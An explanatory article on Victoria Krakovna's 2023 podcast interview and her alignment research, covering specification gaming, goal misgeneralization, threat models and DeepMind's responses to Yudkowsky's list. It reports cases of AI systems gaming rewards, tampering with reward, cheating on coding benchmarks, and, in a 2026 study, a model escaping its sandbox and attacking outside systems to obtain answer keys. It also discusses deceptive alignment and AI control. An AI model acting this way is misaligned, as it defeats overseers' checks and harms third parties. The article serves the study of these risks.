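# Victoria Krakovna on AGI ruin, the sharp left turn and paradigms of AI alignment (The Inside View, January 2023)

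## What is this interview, and where did Krakovna stand?

On 12 January 2023, the podcast *The Inside View* released a conversation of an hour and 52 minutes between its host, Michaël Trazzi, and Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind). It is about the worry that people may build AI systems more capable than themselves, fail to control what those systems aim at, and die as a result. Trazzi wanted guests on the podcast to talk through their own "inside views" of existential risk from AI. An inside view is a person's own picture of how something will go, reasoned from causes rather than borrowed from other experts. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

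Trazzi and Krakovna discussed three posts from the previous year, then took listeners' questions. By the published timestamps, they discussed "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe, and her team's responses to it for about 37 minutes. They talked longest, about 47 minutes, about the "sharp left turn", Nate Soares's argument that an AI system's abilities might suddenly outgrow the methods that had kept it behaving as intended. "Paradigms of AI alignment", Krakovna's overview of the research field, took about 20 minutes. She spoke for herself throughout, not for DeepMind, which matters because two of the three posts came out of discussions within her team, whose members disagreed on many points.

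### AGI, alignment and how a network learns

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system about as capable as people, or more so, across most intellectual tasks. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its designers want and not knowingly act against them. Krakovna defined it in nearly those words in the abstract of a Tufts University talk, *Paradigms of AI alignment*. The word "knowingly" excludes mistakes, such as a medical system recommending the wrong dose because it misread a chart. The system would be misaligned if it understood what the doctors wanted and worked towards something else. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2025), who set out Google DeepMind's approach to AGI safety, treat mistakes and misalignment as separate areas of risk, alongside misuse by people and "structural risks", which arise from interactions among many parties.

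A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI development could lead to catastrophe. Rose Hadshar describes the one that matters most for Krakovna in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023). In it, some AI systems become capable enough to pose the danger, and some of these develop goals that conflict with human goals. Some of the misaligned systems then seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and this leaves humanity permanently disempowered. Each step is a separate claim with its own evidence, so a person can accept that some systems will develop conflicting goals but doubt that they will seek power. Krakovna's team collected several threat models in *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022) and judged them by how useful they were for choosing research projects.

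The second step, about conflicting goals, is easier to understand if you know roughly how engineers train a neural network. A network is a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers start with random weights, feed in an example and measure the error in the output. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little that way. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes *w* − η × (d*L*/d*w*), where *L* is the error, d*L*/d*w* is how steeply the error changes as *w* changes, and η is a small step size.

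A toy network that only multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*, can be trained to turn 2 into 6. Starting from *w* = 1, it outputs 2, and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is −16, so with a step size of 0.05 the weight moves to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6 and the error drops to 5.76. After more steps, the weight settles at 3. A large language model is trained the same way, with billions of weights. Its error measures how little probability it assigned to the word that came next.

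People choose the training data, the error measure and the layout of the network, but they don't directly specify the finished system's goals. If training has produced something that works like a goal, researchers must infer it from the system's behaviour or find it in the weights, and in early 2023 they could do neither reliably.

### Krakovna's work

Krakovna studied mathematics, statistics and computer science, then earned a doctorate in statistics and machine learning at Harvard. As a graduate student she got involved in the rationality community, a loose network of people interested in clear reasoning and often in the dangers of AI, which Yudkowsky's writing had done much to create. In Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, a profile in her own words, she recalls becoming convinced during those years that AI safety was important. This led her to co-found the institute, a non-profit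 that works on risks from powerful technologies, and to steer her thesis towards machine learning models that people can interpret. After the doctorate she joined DeepMind's safety team. She says in the profile that because general AI didn't exist yet, many of her assumptions about it were likely to be wrong, and her work "could be very important or it could be absolutely useless".

Some of her research at DeepMind dealt with side effects, the problem of stopping an agent from causing damage that nobody thought to forbid while it pursues its goal. Other researchers often know her best for a public list of examples of specification gaming, in which an AI system scores well on its stated objective by exploiting a flaw in it. The list had more than 70 examples by the time of Hadshar's review. She also worked on power-seeking, and Hadshar cites a 2023 paper by Krakovna and János Kramár as formal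 support for the claim that agents which learn a goal are likely to seek power.

Since then she has moved towards testing existing models. On her page at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, she gives her current focus as deceptive alignment and AI control. In deceptive alignment, a model has unwanted goals but behaves well in training because it understands that it is being trained. AI control means keeping a model from doing harm even if its goals are bad. On Bluesky in July 2025, she described the worry as AI that "might covertly pursue unintended goals", which researchers also call scheming. One way to look for scheming is a honeypot, a staged opportunity to misbehave. In a forum comment, Krakovna argued for reserving that word for realistic tests in which misbehaving would be a strong sign of misalignment. Her team runs such tests on Google's Gemini models inside the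 company's internal code.

### The posts of 2022

The three posts that Trazzi picked were part of a burst of debate in mid-2022, much of it on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where alignment researchers publish informally. Krakovna's overview of the field appeared on 2 June. Yudkowsky posted his list the same month. He had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, one of the oldest organizations working on alignment and by then one of the most pessimistic. Soares, who ran MIRI, published his post on the sharp left turn about ten days after Yudkowsky's list.

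For the alignment researchers at DeepMind, this raised the question of whether to change what they worked on. They began publishing their answers in August. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) gathers the anonymous views of eight of them on each item of Yudkowsky's list, and a companion series broke Soares's argument into separate claims. Krakovna ran the survey behind the first post. In forum comments, she put the team at about 20 to 25 full-time staff, including a neighbouring group on scalable alignment, and said they could advise on the company's projects but had no power to shut one down.

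When the interview came out, ChatGPT had been public for six weeks and GPT-4 was still two months away.

### How worried was she?

One chapter of the episode concerns Krakovna's chance of dying from unaligned AI before 2100. Yudkowsky and Soares reprint a 2023 exchange on that question in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They do not name the interviewer, but the wording and year fit Trazzi's episode. Krakovna remarked that 2100 was very far away, given how quickly the technology was developing. She then estimated the chance, "off the top of my head", at "like 20 percent or something".

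Later in 2023, AI Impacts, a project that studies the long-run effects of AI, interviewed her about the evidence behind such fears. According to its summary, *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* (last edited on 12 October 2023), she saw around a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction over the next 15 years. Her central threat model was misaligned power-seeking, the chain of steps that Hadshar describes.

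The first answer concerns her own death and the second everyone's extinction, and she gave the first off the cuff, so comparing them is weak evidence. Still, the answers are consistent. If both held, and if AI that killed her would also kill everyone else, about half of the risk up to 2100 would fall within the first 15 years. That is roughly what one would expect from someone who thought of 2100 as very far away.

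People in the field call such a number p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some use the term for literal extinction while others include lesser disasters, and that there is no scientific method for working out the odds. Krakovna used the term when another researcher sorted alignment teams by how hard they thought the problem was. She placed DeepMind's team in the "fairly hard" group, with a p(doom) of 10 to 50%. Her own estimate is consistent with that range, but the range is weak evidence of it, because she was describing a whole team and the other researcher had set the bounds.

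These figures were ordinary for her field. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2022 survey of 738 people from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in which 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. They also quote individual estimates, including about 20% from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and above 80% from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Yudkowsky and Soares were collecting alarmed experts, so their selection leans high. Such odds could still shock people outside the field years later. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely put the danger at 10%, 20% or more.

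Yudkowsky and Soares object to giving a single probability because it doesn't show what the speaker assumes about society's response, and their objection applies to Krakovna's numbers too. One person may say 20% because they think the technical problem is manageable, and another because they think it is very hard but governments will probably step in. In the interview Krakovna called herself "somewhat more optimistic about cooperation", especially between Western AI companies, and contrasted this with MIRI's pessimism. She and Yudkowsky therefore disagree partly about people and institutions, which results about neural networks would not settle.

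### Which claims she found strong

AI Impacts also asked what the worry rested on. Krakovna gave conceptual arguments about 60% of the weight in her thinking and empirical examples about 40%, though she said she was "pulling this out of the air a little bit". The theoretical arguments that influenced her most also have real-world examples. One is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Another is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want the same means, such as resources and staying in operation. She thought this was "a very clear argument" and said that some of the effect is visible in corporations.

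She thought the evidence for specification gaming was strong, given her long list of AI cases and the many parallels in human institutions. But when a language model produces a falsehood, she said it is "a bit of a judgment call" whether the model is exploiting a flaw in its objective or is unable to do better.

She was less sure of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In the known examples, behaviour generalized in a coherent but unwanted way, but the system might have been following a rule of thumb that happened to work in training rather than a learned goal. She thought a proper diagnosis would need better tools for reading a network's internals.

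There was even less direct evidence of power-seeking. Krakovna considered sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with their users, as a possible example, since agreement might build influence. But she thought it was probably an unintentional habit that training had reinforced. She also found it hard to distinguish power-seeking from ordinary rational action.

The threat model Krakovna put at the centre assumes that AI systems will be goal-directed, a step she found poorly supported. She thought theory gives good grounds to expect a system that really pursues goals to seek power, but she was much less sure that systems would pursue goals. Deceptive alignment also depends on goal-directedness, as does goal misgeneralization in any sense stronger than odd behaviour. She believed current systems were not goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking, so its absence was weak evidence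 about later ones.

These doubts deserve some extra weight because Krakovna had an incentive to read the evidence as stronger than it is. In the introduction to the series, *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, AI Impacts' interviewers warn that everyone they spoke to had this incentive because they already worked on reducing the risk. Krakovna still described the evidence for several links in her own threat model as weak.

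Krakovna was unsure whether AI systems would become goal-directed. Some theorists hold that capable systems will drift towards pursuing goals consistently, because inconsistent choices are wasteful, but she thought this was still unsettled. She had seen no convincing evidence of goal-directedness in language models, and thought it might come less naturally to them than to systems built by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards for their actions. But a language model that can imitate people can also imitate them making plans. She told AI Impacts that she would not be surprised if clearer cases of systems with wrong goals turned up, nor very surprised if they never did.

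## How do AI systems end up pursuing the wrong goal?

Krakovna's overview, "Paradigms of AI alignment", compares three versions of an AI system's objective, using terms from an earlier DeepMind taxonomy. The ideal specification is what the designers have in mind. The design specification is what they actually implement, such as a reward function (a formula that scores what the system does). The revealed specification is the objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. If the revealed specification differs from the ideal one, the system isn't doing what its designers want.

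Outer alignment means that the design specification matches the ideal one, so the points reward what the designers care about. Inner alignment means that the revealed specification matches the design specification, so the system pursues the points. A system can also break down, like a robot that stumbles on ground unlike any in its training. Such breakdowns also make the revealed specification differ from the design specification, but Krakovna expected them to matter less as systems became more capable, while wrong goals would remain a problem.

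### A flawed objective

In one boat-racing video game, the designers wanted an agent to race around the course. They gave it points for hitting green blocks along the track, which seemed a reasonable measure of progress. The agent found a spot where it could circle and hit the same few blocks over and over. It crashed into other boats, set its own boat on fire and never finished the race, yet it scored more than it would have by following the course.

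The designers wanted the agent to race (the ideal specification) but rewarded it for collecting points from blocks (the design specification). The agent's behaviour showed that it was pursuing those points, so inner alignment held and outer alignment failed. This is specification gaming, and the agent's skill made it worse, because a clumsier agent might never have found the loop.

The problem remains when people judge the behaviour instead of writing a formula. In another of Krakovna's examples, human evaluators watched a robot hand through a camera and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, and only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators' approval served as the design specification, and it rewarded how the hand looked from one angle. People who rate a language model's answers face the same problem when they can't check whether a convincing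 answer is true.

Objectives also go wrong when they leave out something important. An agent rewarded only for reaching a destination will knock over a vase in its way to save time. Krakovna also described reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the channel that delivers its reward. Her example was a small grid world where the agent earns reward for diamonds but can move the word "reward" next to the more plentiful rocks. In 2022, she did not consider tampering an issue for existing systems.

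### A correct objective and a wrong goal

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the agent a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. This reward matched the goal they intended, so outer alignment held. But throughout training, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

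The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its behaviour revealed the goal "go right", which differs from the design specification, so this case of goal misgeneralization is a failure of inner alignment.

A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels in the same way. The agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since an agent can run into a coin by accident. The trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points may come only from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, not from seeking the coin.

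Because the coin was always at the far right during training, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right would both earn 10 per level. Gradient descent works only from the score, which did not distinguish the two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper that Krakovna co-wrote, explains more generally that two settings of a network's weights can do equally well on the training data but very differently on new data. Which one training produces depends on what that kind of network learns most easily, and partly on its random initial weights.

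When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. The difference in reward between pursuing the coin and only running right was small. As a rough calculation, suppose an agent that only runs right still hits a randomly placed coin 55% of the time. It then misses the coin in 45% of those 2% of levels, or 0.9% of all levels, so its average reward drops from 10 to about 9.91.

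It is hard to know which features to vary, and Krakovna noted that it is hard to ensure variety in every feature that might matter. The coin's position becomes an obvious choice once someone has seen the agent run past the coin.

Even "go right" was a guess about what the agent had learned, because "go to the wall" would have explained the same runs. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it in all 114 cases. The system also has a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and they did not change significantly with whether a coin was visible. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, which makes it hard to say that a network has a single goal.

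### Goal or habit?

Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization if, in a new situation, the system could do the intended task, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead of the intended one.

One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and losing points, although it could see the losses. Doing nothing would have scored about zero, so its competence at navigating made the result worse. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was an ordinary breakdown with no sign of a goal.

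They found a milder case in Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights. They showed it ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown letters and then works out a sum. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" It behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question before answering.

Gopher may have picked up a habit rather than a goal. The definition covers both, since it doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally. That makes the examples easier to establish but weaker as evidence for the danger, because a real goal of asking needless questions might lead a system to invent new ways to create chances to ask them, while a habit wouldn't. This difference is behind Krakovna's remark to AI Impacts that the evidence was weaker here than for specification gaming.

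Langosco and colleagues tried to measure the difference in a small grid world. They calculated how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for a particular square, and how probable it would be if an arbitrary policy with no goal had produced it. From this they put the probability of being goal-directed above 99.9% for an agent that reliably went to where its target used to be, and at about 7% for one that had only memorized a route and got lost. The method needs a list of possible goals and a probability for each, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so it can't yet show whether a language model is goal-directed.

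### Trouble with "outer" and "inner"

The two-part scheme had critics inside Krakovna's team. Rohin Shah, lead author on the goal misgeneralization paper, gave more than ten full-time alignment researchers two descriptions of the same AI failure, the second of which added information to the first. Most of them called the first outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment. Shah published this result on 6 January 2023, six days before Trazzi released the interview.

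The alignment researcher Alex Turner raised another objection. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023) summarizes the usual strategy as capturing what people want in a training objective, training on it, and getting the AI to care only about that objective. Turner argued that each step contains a needless difficulty or assumption. A reward is a tool for shaping a system during training, and it can do that without being right in every conceivable situation and without the finished system caring about reward at all.

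Krakovna's colleagues sorted failures more strictly. They called feedback good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. If any feedback during training was bad, the failure counts as specification gaming. If the feedback was good and the system still went wrong in new situations while keeping its skills, it counts as goal misgeneralization. They admitted that a single bad rating among a huge number would change the label from goal misgeneralization to specification gaming, even if that rating made no difference to the outcome.

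Krakovna has since changed her terms. In her abstract for Tufts University, she gave "outer and inner alignment" as examples of what researchers work on. In a later abstract for the University of Maryland, she replaced these with "reward design and generalization". The newer terms describe two tasks, choosing good rewards and getting good behaviour in new situations. Researchers can use them without assigning every failure to one or the other.

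### What researchers can work on

The rest of Krakovna's framework stayed the same after the terminology changed. She divides alignment research into components, which are parts of an aligned system, and enablers, which make the components easier to get right. Her talk at EA Connect 2025 still had "components and enablers" in its title.

The main component for outer alignment is scalable oversight, a family of methods for helping people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and each has an incentive to expose flaws in the other's case. A debater could have pointed out that the robot hand was nowhere near the ball. Debate depends on truth being easier to defend than falsehood. In iterated distillation and amplification, an AI learns to imitate a person's judgement, the person uses it to help with harder questions, and a new AI learns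 from the assisted judgements. A third line of work, eliciting latent knowledge, tries to get a model to report honestly what it knows. Its proponents thought this might be possible without first working out what honesty or agency is, but Krakovna was somewhat pessimistic about that.

To improve inner alignment, she suggested training on more varied data, as in the coin example. A system might also keep track of every goal that fits its training, though how it should weigh those goals is unclear. A model that hides its goals would be harder to deal with. For that case, she suggested interpretability and debate, where an opponent could point out the deception.

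Krakovna listed interpretability as an enabler because reading a network's internals could reveal an unwanted goal before it affects behaviour. Researchers study bad incentives, such as the incentive to avoid being shut down, to learn what to look for and which designs to avoid. In foundational work, they try to define things like agency and to find out whether AI systems will naturally form concepts that people share. If the systems do, it will be easier to read their internals and to tell them what we want.

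### From a wrong goal to a catastrophe

Krakovna and seven colleagues published "Clarifying AI X-risk" on 1 November 2022 to explain how the kind of failure that leaves a boat harmlessly going in circles could end in disaster. She included it in the forum collection *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022). They asked what would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe if misaligned AI did cause one, so their answer doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

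In the team's consensus threat model, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization both contribute. Some training feedback is bad, and even good feedback is consistent with several goals, so a capable system ends up with one its designers didn't intend. The system is a consequentialist, meaning it chooses actions for their expected outcomes, and it seeks power to achieve those outcomes. The team found this pattern in five earlier threat models, including those of Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, and noted that those models would still hold if only one of the two causes were present.

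One commenter on the post thought the story had too many parts. The commenter argued that human ratings already reward answers that mislead the raters, as with the robot hand, so a system can become deceptive without planning anything. If companies then hand much of the economy to such systems because they are profitable, people could lose control while every measure they watch looks good. A co-author of the post replied that a threat model should cover most of the risk and also give researchers something to work on. A system that deceives for a reason must compute that reason somewhere, and researchers could look for that computation. The co-author guessed that a catastrophe from misalignment was about 20 times as likely to involve such deception as not.

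That ratio is only a guess. The disagreement matters for research because, if deceptive behaviour comes from habits that training happened to reward, a search of the network's internals may find no plan to deceive.

Krakovna later wrote that she still endorsed the consensus model and used it in her talks, though her doubts about goal-directedness in language models also applied to the part about deceptive alignment. In a forum comment, she distinguished the language model, as a simulator, from the agents it simulates, which may have their own goals. As she understood it, a pure simulator would not become misaligned just by becoming more capable, because it would remain myopic, directed only at its immediate prediction. The worry would then be about the simulated agents.

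### Has specification gaming got worse?

In her overview, Krakovna expected that specification gaming would only get worse as systems became smarter and better at optimizing for the wrong goal. Researchers can now check this prediction against several years of language models. They usually call the behaviour reward hacking in these models.

The most direct comparison is in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026). They examined 3,810 runs in which AI agents had passed a benchmark task, looking for passes obtained by cheating. They counted a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had used a specific trick, that it had chosen the trick knowingly, and that the trick had a bearing on the grade. Language models did most of the judging, and they agreed with the human verdict in all 31 cases where two human reviewers had agreed. On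 SWEBench Pro, a set of programming tasks, violation rates rose steeply and then collapsed.

| Developer | Model | Passed tasks with a confirmed violation | Tasks compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 24% | 49 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 73% | 49 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 11% | 36 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 2% | 104 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 104 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 96 |

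A common trick was to look up the reference solution in the saved history of the code. A model that stops doing this may fail the task instead, and failed tasks aren't counted, which could make the newer models look better. The effect is modest, however. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 cheated on 24 and Fable 5.1 on four. Luo and colleagues also warn that the test conditions differed between models. The rate of cheating also depends heavily on the opportunities to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was only 13% on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1.

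Other measurements also suggest that reward hacking doesn't simply rise with capability. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how well coding agents do on tests they can see and on tests they can't. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, compares that last figure with the 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model without the same reinforcement learning. This suggests that the training method can matter more than general ability, at least in one family of models. Across the 21 games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a model's rate of cheating in one setting did not predict its rate in another, so there is no single tendency to measure.

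Krakovna's forecast has not held up on how often models cheat, but it does better on how much harm cheating can do. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. They meant this to represent a plausible training run in which nobody had worked hard to prevent reward hacking.

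The model learned to cheat during training, and then went much further in new situations. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward function, which Krakovna had described four years earlier as a future problem. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorized attack, which suggests that learning to cheat caused the attacks.

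These results support the first half of the consensus threat model. Flawed rewards produced something that works like a goal of satisfying the grader, and the model kept pursuing it in situations it had not met in training. The results give less support to the second half. Where there was no clear grader, or no misbehaviour that would earn a high reward, the model appeared aligned, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond its task.

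That good behaviour also made the problem hard to detect, because ordinary alignment tests gave little sign of it. Anthropic reported the same difficulty in September 2026, after some of its released models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It said its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe. It added that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, but the low rates for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra show that reward hacking can still fall sharply from one model to the next.

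## How much of the case for AGI ruin did she and her colleagues accept?

Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" has 43 numbered items in three parts. The first nine are about strategy. He argues that AI systems won't stop at human ability, and that one far beyond it could overpower everyone. People must align it on the first attempt that matters, because nobody would survive a failure to try again. They can't just decline to build it, since the necessary chips are everywhere and several other developers will catch up with the first within about two years. The next 27 items are technical difficulties. Developers can safely train an unaligned system only while it is weak, so its good behaviour has to carry over to situations unlike any in its training. Training doesn't reliably produce the goal it rewards, and nobody can read a network's internals well enough to check. In the last seven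 items, he argues that civilization's response is inadequate, because safety researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and there is no plan.

Yudkowsky would settle for a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He accepted that the problem might be solvable with a century and unlimited retries, but thought people were not on course to solve it in time, on the first try, with the methods they had.

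### What the ratings show

In Krakovna's survey, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight members of the team rated the items on a scale from agree to disagree. The published tables sort the answers to each item by agreement, so readers can't trace one person's views across items. The team's summary lists nine items with the most agreement, four with the most disagreement and 16 that divided the team.

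These ratings overstate how much of Yudkowsky's case the team accepted because, as the team admitted, people often agreed with a statement but not with what it implied about the risk. One statement was that if we discovered a medium-strength AI was planning to kill us, we still wouldn't know how to build a stronger one that wasn't. All four people who commented mostly agreed, but one added that such a discovery would dramatically change the debate about AI risk, and another hoped researchers could use interpretability during training to avoid getting such a system at all. The team concluded that it should have collected separate scores for each statement and its implications.

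Still, the team accepted some of the list's central claims. Members agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, although one noted that this depends heavily on the words "sufficiently high" in Yudkowsky's phrase "sufficiently high cognitive powers". Another doubted his story of how it would happen, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and gets someone to mix the resulting proteins into a microscopic factory. That person thought a system that could only write text might take over by advising many people who tend to defer to it, if nobody was careful.

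The team also largely agreed about inner misalignment. One member thought Yudkowsky had overstated it, because training a system on an objective usually pushes it toward that objective.

### Useful and harmful creativity

Another widely accepted claim is that an AI able to solve the problems we care about will also be able to solve problems we don't want it to solve. Yudkowsky compares this to driving, where any method that can drive a red car can also drive a blue one.

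Krakovna defended this point in the interview when Trazzi asked whether an AI would find plans for disempowering humanity in its training data or would have to go beyond the data. She doubted that the internet contains many plans that would work, and thought that getting past society's defences "requires thinking differently from humans". She compared this to Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had generalized from its training to a move that no human had thought of.

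Krakovna thought it would be hard to remove an AI's ability to find harmful creative solutions without also removing its ability to find useful ones. An AI would need the same inventiveness to cure cancer or help people solve coordination problems.

A LessWrong reader replied that taking over might not need a Move 37. Societies have known weaknesses that they have not fixed, such as poor defences against pandemics, and an AI could exploit one without any new ideas. If so, AI becomes dangerous at a lower level of ability than Krakovna supposed, though governments could reduce the danger by fixing the weaknesses. But the reader moves from disempowering humanity to destroying it without justifying the step. An AI that depends on power stations and chip factories would also need a way to keep them running after an attack, and it is much less likely to find that part of the plan on the internet.

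In April 2026, a LessWrong writer who had reviewed the whole list argued that Yudkowsky's item about unwanted abilities had proved wrong. AI companies were spending billions of dollars on training for particular tasks, and a model trained on one skill improved at it much faster than at others. A company might therefore train a model for safety work, such as catching other models' cheating, without giving it every dangerous skill. A commenter objected that this works only at the margin, because training that produces a much better programmer also produces a better lawyer. The skills companies train hardest, software engineering and AI research, are also among those that people worried about AI most want to hold back. The writer was sure that the companies had measured how much such training improves other skills, but the companies say little about it.

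Krakovna's argument can hold even if AI systems are quite specialized, because the same skill can have good and bad uses. For example, a model that finds security flaws in a program can fix them or use them to break in.

### Learning before the first critical try

Yudkowsky thought most of the danger came from having to get alignment right on the first critical try. All four team members who commented mostly agreed, but two called the claim misleading and pointed to an objection by Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback.

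Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He accepted that people must succeed on the first critical try, but argued that they can learn from experiments and failures before it. Researchers can study small versions of alignment failures, as they did with the agent that ran past its coin. He thought the greater difficulty was institutional, because nothing forces a company to solve alignment before it builds AGI.

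The April 2026 writer thought the intervening years favoured Christiano. Developers release one model after another, and the methods that worked on the last model only have to work on the next. A commenter replied that danger need not grow as smoothly as ability. Each model might look fairly harmless until one that is only slightly more capable than the last can fake its test results, tamper with the training of its successors and copy itself elsewhere.

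Krakovna's colleague Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, discussed the same difficulty in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in December 2025 for the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Shah, who also spoke only for himself, conceded that safety methods would have to keep working as AI systems became strong enough to take over. A system that knew where that point lay could behave well until it got there. But he expected the underlying problems, such as how to oversee a system that outthinks its overseers, to appear early enough for researchers to work on them.

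How much people can learn in advance also affects how much they need a plan. Yudkowsky wrote that a world that survives would have had a public, written plan decades ago, and this was one of the four items the team rejected most. Christiano rejected it too, and saw no reason to defer to Yudkowsky about what successful plans look like. But he granted that no existing plan was very likely to work without a lot of iteration, and that a clearer plan would help if the problem was severe and arrived quickly.

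### Is catastrophe the default?

Shah told 80,000 Hours that he had seen no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment would happen by default. He thought several arguments made it plausible, and that this was reason enough to work on preventing it. He declined to address Yudkowsky's case in detail because he saw it as a deep worldview, in which a reply to one part tends to bring up another. He agreed that it makes misaligned goals plausible, but did not see how Yudkowsky got from there to "extremely likely".

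Shah granted that training on inaccurate feedback could easily teach an AI to deceive people. But he expected companies to train AI systems on tasks lasting a week or a month at most, not a year. He thought this would most naturally produce a system that seeks whatever reward it can get in that time, whereas taking over the world makes sense only for a system with much longer-term goals. Short-term deception might generalize into such goals, but he did not think people should expect it to.

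Anthropic's later experiment with a reward-seeking model fits this prediction fairly well, though the model's simulated attacks on other companies suggest that a system with only short-term goals can still do serious harm.

Krakovna had also become somewhat more hopeful. In a review of the survey written around the end of 2023, she guessed that the team's views had stayed much the same or shifted somewhat towards disagreement with Yudkowsky. She also revisited several of the cruxes, the questions behind the team's disagreements. One was whether AI would become useful for alignment research before it became good at advanced deception. She thought it was slightly better at alignment research so far, since models could already write tests and critiques, but that this could change. Another was whether capable systems tend to become consequentialist. She found the best language models "surprisingly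 non-consequentialist for their level of capability". She was more cautious about whether developers would know how capable their models were, because it was not yet clear how well the new tests measured the right things.

Christiano became more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026), he put the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years.

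He gave two reasons. Once AI fully automates AI research, algorithms might improve more in six months than they have in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Companies also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and he thought recent incidents showed that this could lead the agents to undermine human control. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that by November he was saying the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

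Shah gave the interview nine months before Christiano's statement, so it doesn't address the conclusions Christiano drew from the events of 2026. They also answered different questions. A 10% risk in a single year is alarming, but it is compatible with Shah's view that we shouldn't expect catastrophe.

### Does anyone need a pivotal act?

The team disagreed most sharply with Yudkowsky about what to do. He argued that a small group must carry out a pivotal act, a discrete, powerful action that stops anyone else from deploying unaligned AGI.

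Yudkowsky argued that if a careful company builds AGI first but makes only a weak, safe system, a less careful rival will build a dangerous one some months later. So the careful company has to use its AI to stop all its rivals while there are still few of them. His example was to have microscopic machines burn every GPU, the type of chip on which companies train AI. He chose this as a slight overestimate of the power required, not as a recommendation. He argued that no AI weak enough to be harmless could do anything comparable, so the company would have to run a system capable of killing everyone and rely on having aligned it.

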